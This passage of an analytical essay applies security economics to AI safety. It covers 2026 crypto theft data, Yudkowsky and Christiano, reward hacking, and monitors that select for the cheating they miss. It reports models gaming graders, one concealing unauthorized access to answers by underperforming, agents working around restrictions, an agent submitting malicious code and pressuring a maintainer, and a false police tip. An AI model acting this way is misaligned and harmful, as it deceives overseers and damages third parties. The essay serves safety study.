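Bono also argues that each defender's private spending pushes attackers towards others, so organizations spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing warnings. This argument is an informal extension of the model, and it depends on attackers having to choose among victims, which cheap labour makes less necessary. An attacker with the resources to attack two companies has no reason to spare one because the other is easier. Each company's defences then divert fewer attacks to others, but the company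 can no longer rely on being a slightly harder target.

### Losses in late 2026

The figures for November 2026 don't show the flood of small thefts from obscure smart contracts that we would expect if cheap AI labour had already transformed this kind of theft. iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026) reports that the security company PeckShield counted $268.8 million stolen in 64 hacks, with half the money coming from one bank. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK, another security company, counted $268.2 million in losses, of which $207.6 million came from 11 breaches of wallets, which hold the keys to people's cryptocurrency.

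Wallet breaches accounted for 77% of the money stolen, but the benchmarks don't cover them because they test attacks on contract code. The counts may also miss many small thefts, because a $1,000 loss from an abandoned contract attracts little attention. The number of such thefts could already have risen sharply without much effect on the totals.

Monthly totals are also a poor guide to trends. PeckShield's November figure was 95.9% lower than October's, which implies that thieves took about $6.6 billion in October. Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026) reports more than $7.5 billion in thefts for the year by mid-November. The article is AI-written, and its figure may rest on a different count, but if it is roughly right, October accounted for most of the year's losses. A few very large thefts can produce a total like that even if the cost of an ordinary attack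 hasn't changed.

Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which seems at odds with the loss figures. But attackers can make many more attempts without earning more, especially if defenders stop most of the attempts or victims refuse to pay. Researchers can't tell from the public totals whether the extra attempts are profitable, because those totals don't include what small victims lose or what attackers spend.

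## When the adversary is an optimizing AI

The attackers discussed so far are people or AI systems doing a person's work. Some AI researchers also worry about attacks from the AI system itself or the process that trains it. Developers try to limit what a model does, and both training and the model's own planning can push against those limits. If this pressure resembles an attack, AI developers are in the position of the defender in the maxim. The economic rebuttals may then offer them little reassurance, because an AI system doesn't have to earn money from its attacks.

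### Optimization without an enemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known case for judging AI safety by the standards of security. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write.

Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input. Of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs, 10^100 make the program misbehave, or about one in 10^2,300. If the program had received a billion random inputs a second since the beginning of the universe, the total would be about 4 × 10^26, almost certainly without a single bad one. But an attacker who understands the program doesn't choose inputs at random and may be able to construct a bad one.

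Amber takes this to mean that the programmer faces an enemy who may be cleverer. Coral calls that almost right, but thinks the optimization matters more than the enemy. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can drive a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody intends harm. Training selects behaviours that score well, and a capable agent selects plans that achieve its goal. If a behaviour the designers failed to rule out scores better than the one they wanted, strong selection will tend to find it.

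The dialogue distinguishes two ways of responding. People with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block each one. They might encrypt a file of passwords, hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide the second one. But someone who can read the first two hidden files can probably read the rest, so seven layers may protect the passwords little better than two. The deeper response is to stop relying on the file staying secret, by hashing the passwords so that even the computer can't recover them.

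Yudkowsky applied this to AI after someone doubted that a system could become much more capable overnight while nobody was watching. He argued that safety shouldn't depend on who is right about the speed. Developers should build a system that stops after a fixed amount of improvement and waits for a programmer to check it, whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond. He also argued that they should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and rely on safeguards to make it fail.

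A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, discusses entirely new systems. Someone who builds a simple website can look up how others guard against attackers, but the builders of a new kind of system have to invent their own best practices and may not know which of their assumptions will come under pressure.

The example of the rare inputs shows that a directed search can find what chance would miss, but not that anything in an AI system is searching for ways to do harm. Showing that takes further arguments, for instance that people can't specify exactly what they want, that strongly optimizing an imperfect measure makes it diverge from what it was supposed to measure, and that more resources would help an agent with almost any goal. If those arguments fail, the comparison with security is weak.

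### Who is the enemy during training?

When developers start to train a model, no adversary is working against them. A filter that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop hardly any, because attackers study it and change their methods. A training method that gives a model good values 99 times out of 100 doesn't become less reliable in this way, since nothing in the training process studies the method to defeat it. Users do try to trick finished models into misbehaving, but then the adversaries are the users. A model with bad values could become an adversary later, but it can't sabotage the training that already produced it.

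A system can have holes and still behave well. Torture or starvation could probably make almost any decent person do something terrible, so decent people try to avoid such situations. Similarly, a model that avoids inputs that would corrupt it is much safer than one that seeks them out, even if the same inputs would corrupt both.

Paul Christiano, who also researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but not the comparison with an enemy who is always there. Christiano (2022) argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that AI systems that try to cause trouble exist only if people have already failed at a significant part of alignment, while people trying to prevent trouble exist in any case.

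Christiano also thinks natural selection is a weaker analogy for training than animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they select for. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would have been friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them had carefully continued the breeding, it might not have failed until their descendants were far more capable than we are.

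Developers can also learn from failures. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first attempt where failure would be catastrophic, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments. He complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Researchers can produce small alignment failures in a laboratory, study them and revise their methods, which is more practice than most defenders get against a real attacker. They can also check many kinds of work far more easily than they could do it.

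Christiano gives some of the best replies to these objections in his list of agreements. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to fix failures that don't hurt sales. And probably no one would be happy to see an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximize any reward function as hard as possible. Christiano is more hopeful about training in which the reward function becomes smarter along with the model. So the two researchers agree that enough optimization will find the hole in any fixed measure, and differ mainly over whether people can keep improving the measure in time.

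The absence of an enemy is therefore a good reply to anyone who imagines a hostile mind from the first day of training, but a weaker reply to Coral, whose argument requires only selection. Developers cannot always avoid rewarding bad actions, because they often use a second AI model to do the scoring, and nobody knows exactly what that model will reward.

### Training against a flawed grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another AI model. Reward hacking happens when the model scores well through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that recent leading models still reward hack, that the models' methods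 have become more varied and sophisticated, and that some cases have led to real-world incidents.

A grader can be flawed even if its code has no mistakes. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an isolated test environment in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Such a scorer rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

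Most of the maxim's assumptions fit this case unusually well. Attempts are cheap and numerous, and the developer pays for all of them because the search happens during training. The grader usually stays the same for a whole training run, and there is no easier target to switch to. The score is itself the payoff, so there is no need to turn a successful attack into money, a step that holds back many criminals. Exploiting a flawed smart contract comes close, but the thief may still struggle to sell the stolen tokens.

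The assumption that the defender learns nothing from an attempt fails when the adversary is a model in training. The developer can record every answer the model gives, while a bank sees only the attacks that reach it. A developer who finds a flaw can also repair the grader and restart from a copy of the model saved before the cheating began, whereas a bank cannot undo a robbery. This advantage depends on somebody noticing the flaw, because the score alone will look like progress.

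### How one lucky cheat spreads

Suppose a model answers the same hard question eight times, and the answers differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Seven answers fail and score 0. The eighth exploits a flaw in the grader and scores 1, so the average is one-eighth. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each answer with this average. The cheating answer is seven-eighths above it, so training makes that answer more likely and the other seven slightly less likely. The model then cheats a little more often on similar questions, which gives training more cheating to reward.

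If the other seven answers had solved the task without exploiting the flaw, all eight would have scored 1 and training would not have favored any of them. A flaw therefore matters most on tasks the model can't yet do properly. As with the work-averse attacker, a hole goes unused while there is an easier way to get the same return.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Let *s* be 1 for an answer that uses the flaw and 0 for any other answer. Let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies an answer's probability. The change in the share of answers that use the flaw is then

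Cov(ω, *s*)

which is the covariance between the two, or how far they rise and fall together. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait itself. Here that term is zero, since the same answer uses the flaw or doesn't, whichever version of the model wrote it. If a share *q* of answers use the flaw, the covariance works out as

*q*(1 − *q*)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the average factor for answers that use the flaw and ω₀ the average for the others. When *q* is zero the change is zero, however large the reward would have been.

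Rarity gives much less protection than absence. Suppose that each update doubles the odds that an answer uses the flaw:

| Share of answers using the flaw at the start | After 10 updates | After 20 updates | After 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 51% | 99.9% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Making the flaw a thousand times rarer at the start delays its spread by only ten updates. But the table describes the average effect, and a training run can reward only the answers that the model gives. The formula for the maxim applies again, where *n* is the number of answers and *p* is the chance that a given answer uses the flaw. One small experiment by Soubki and colleagues used 12,800 answers per run. If *p* were one in a million, a run of that size would have a 1.3% chance of producing an answer that uses the flaw. A run with ten million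 answers would almost certainly produce one.

So training never directly rewards a flaw that the model never samples. Soubki and colleagues illustrated the limiting case with a toy model of 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that correlated with good answers spread even though the reward ignored it, and a trait that correlated with bad answers declined. A trait that none of the answers had could not spread or decline.

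Unlike changing an entry in a table of answers, training a language model on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. A model rewarded during training for exploiting one test may become more likely to look for flaws in other tests, including flaws it has never tried to exploit. The developer would then have to address this general tendency as well as the individual flaws.

### A sound grader and a bad lesson

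Closing every hole in the grader would not be enough either. Soubki and colleagues gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about which answer another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. The models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The grader had scored every answer correctly, but the choice of questions was flawed because it rewarded models for following hints as if they had done the sum. A model that can't do the sum gets only a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and at least half by following hints like those in training.

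Developers can add a monitor that penalizes the cheating it detects, but the penalty can select for cheating the monitor misses. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 answers and the monitor catches 95 of them. Penalties make cheating like the 95 rarer, while cheating like the other five still gets full reward and becomes more common. After enough training, most of the remaining cheating may be the kind the monitor misses, and the monitor's falling count will make the problem look solved. Hu and colleagues warn that a monitor useful early in training can stop detecting cheating later.

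Their alternative is to train on the detected cheating instead of punishing it. They confine what the model learns from those answers to a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and delete that set after training. In their tests, this could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed. Like a defence that removes a class of flaws, the method doesn't need to recognize every member of the class. They tried it only on small models with simple monitors, so it isn't yet a remedy for the largest ones.

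Sometimes a better grader is enough. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI auditor to look for hidden bad behaviour in other models. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation by itself, and the auditor learned to exploit both, by producing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same target, and added harmless targets so that always raising the alarm no longer scored well.

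The new grader worked better. The auditor's score for the quality of its investigations rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. This supports Christiano's point about trial and error, because the researchers noticed that the first two graders had failed and lost some computing time as a result. It also shows why noticing such failures matters, since a developer who looked only at the first scores would have thought the auditor was getting better at finding problems.

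### Do models learn to aim at the grader?

A model can exploit a flaw without knowing that a grader exists, just as a moth can be camouflaged without knowing about birds. More worryingly, training could teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its users or developers want. Such a model would behave as intended whenever the grader rewarded the right thing, so developers couldn't distinguish it from a well-meaning model with ordinary tests.

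In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the marks its documents associated with the grader, the model is following the grader.

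The grader and the users must have conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's wishes, and models assumed that everybody else wanted the same. A model might then use double quotation marks to please its users, because it had inferred their taste from the grader's. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the task itself, since a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and sided with the users.

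To check the method, they trained three models, each to satisfy a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later copies favored the grader more than earlier copies did. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, the results changed comparatively little.

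In a further test, of honesty, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. Some documents said that the grader rewarded completion while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others said the opposite.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents said the grader rewards completion | 40% | 87% |
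| Documents said the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the earlier copy's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the later copy's odds by about 68.

The 87% was close to the later copy's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made the model keep its promise nearly every time. This is partly good news, because the reward a model expects can make it honest, but only for as long as the model expects that reward.

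Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. This is some evidence that rewarding one kind of exploit can change a model's behaviour beyond that exploit.

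These results don't describe o3 as OpenAI released it, because the tested copies had no safety training. The documents also changed more than the intended belief. They made the earlier copy break its promise much less often whichever side the grader was on, probably because so many of the documents discussed honesty. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

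The effect may not be universal either. In December, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning turns a model into a reward-seeker.

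One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them can earn reward in 10,000 updates. With a thousand kinds, it can earn reward in only 100. The habit of working out what the grader checks is useful on every kind, so it can earn reward throughout the run in both cases. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

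*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes another toy model, in which the starting point matters because behaviour that is already common earns reward more often and so becomes more common still. Developers could use this to their advantage by making honest behaviour common before reinforcement learning begins.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) turns such reasoning into a general framework. It splits the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it, so researchers can measure each one. The paper tests the framework on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

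If that is right, a standard remedy for narrow tricks may favour the more general habit. When a model has learned a narrow trick, developers often remove it by training the model on a wider range of tasks, where the trick fails. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that extra training can't penalize a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what every grader will reward.

Newer models show signs of such habits. Højmark and colleagues cite METR, an evaluator, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same tools. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In that case, at least, the concealment could have kept the defender from learning from the attempt.

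### A deployed agent with a goal

A deployed AI agent has far fewer chances than a training run. It has limited time and computing power, it may get only a few tries at a task, and the people or systems it deals with can notice what it does. If one copy finds a way around an obstacle, other copies don't automatically learn it. In these respects, an agent is more like a human intruder than like the process that trained it.

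An optimizing AI, unlike a criminal, does not have to meet Herley's profit condition. An attack benefits it by advancing its task, and whoever set the task pays the costs. Ordinary people therefore lose the protection of being unprofitable to attack. Anyone whose website or software lies between the AI and its goal can become a target.

Two investigations published in October 2026 describe an example of this. In July, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

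When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so the failure doesn't look like simple ignorance.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers a wider set of cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

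In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. According to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". No criminal looking for money would have chosen this target, and Haiku 4.5 was far from Anthropic's most capable model.

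Delay matters because so many copies of a model work at once. If a model handles a million tasks a day and takes a harmful shortcut in one of every 100,000, it takes ten shortcuts a day, or about 600 in two months. A correction that makes shortcuts a hundred times rarer would reduce that to one every ten days. The developer can apply the correction to every copy it runs, without waiting for millions of owners to install it. Few defenders against human attackers can do anything similar, because catching one attacker doesn't change how the others behave.

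Sharing also has drawbacks. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so their failures aren't independent, and an obstacle that leads one copy to take a harmful shortcut may lead thousands to do the same. Corrections don't reach copies of open models that other people have downloaded. Customers can also unintentionally undo some of the developer's work. *Alignment by Socialization* points out that selection continues after training, because a customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one. Customers who see only the finished work may reward an agent for taking a harmful shortcut.

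The newer Claude models that AISI tried in the same scenario attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Training may have made them better behaved, or they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show which. This is a problem for the view that developers can test safeguards and revise them. Revision works if behaviour in a test predicts behaviour outside it, but the later copy of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed the grader would reward.

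Neither investigation shows that a model had a lasting hostile aim. The agents were working around obstacles to their tasks, whereas a model that wanted to harm people would presumably try to do so across unrelated tasks. So the critics are right that these systems weren't enemies from the start. But the maintainer of the software project still faced malicious code and fake accounts, which fits Coral's claim that optimization can have the same effects as an adversary without any hostile motive.

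Both organizations could investigate, replay the scenario and change their practices partly because the harm was small. People can do this only while they can still correct the system, so a low average failure rate is little reassurance about an AI that would need only one decisive success.
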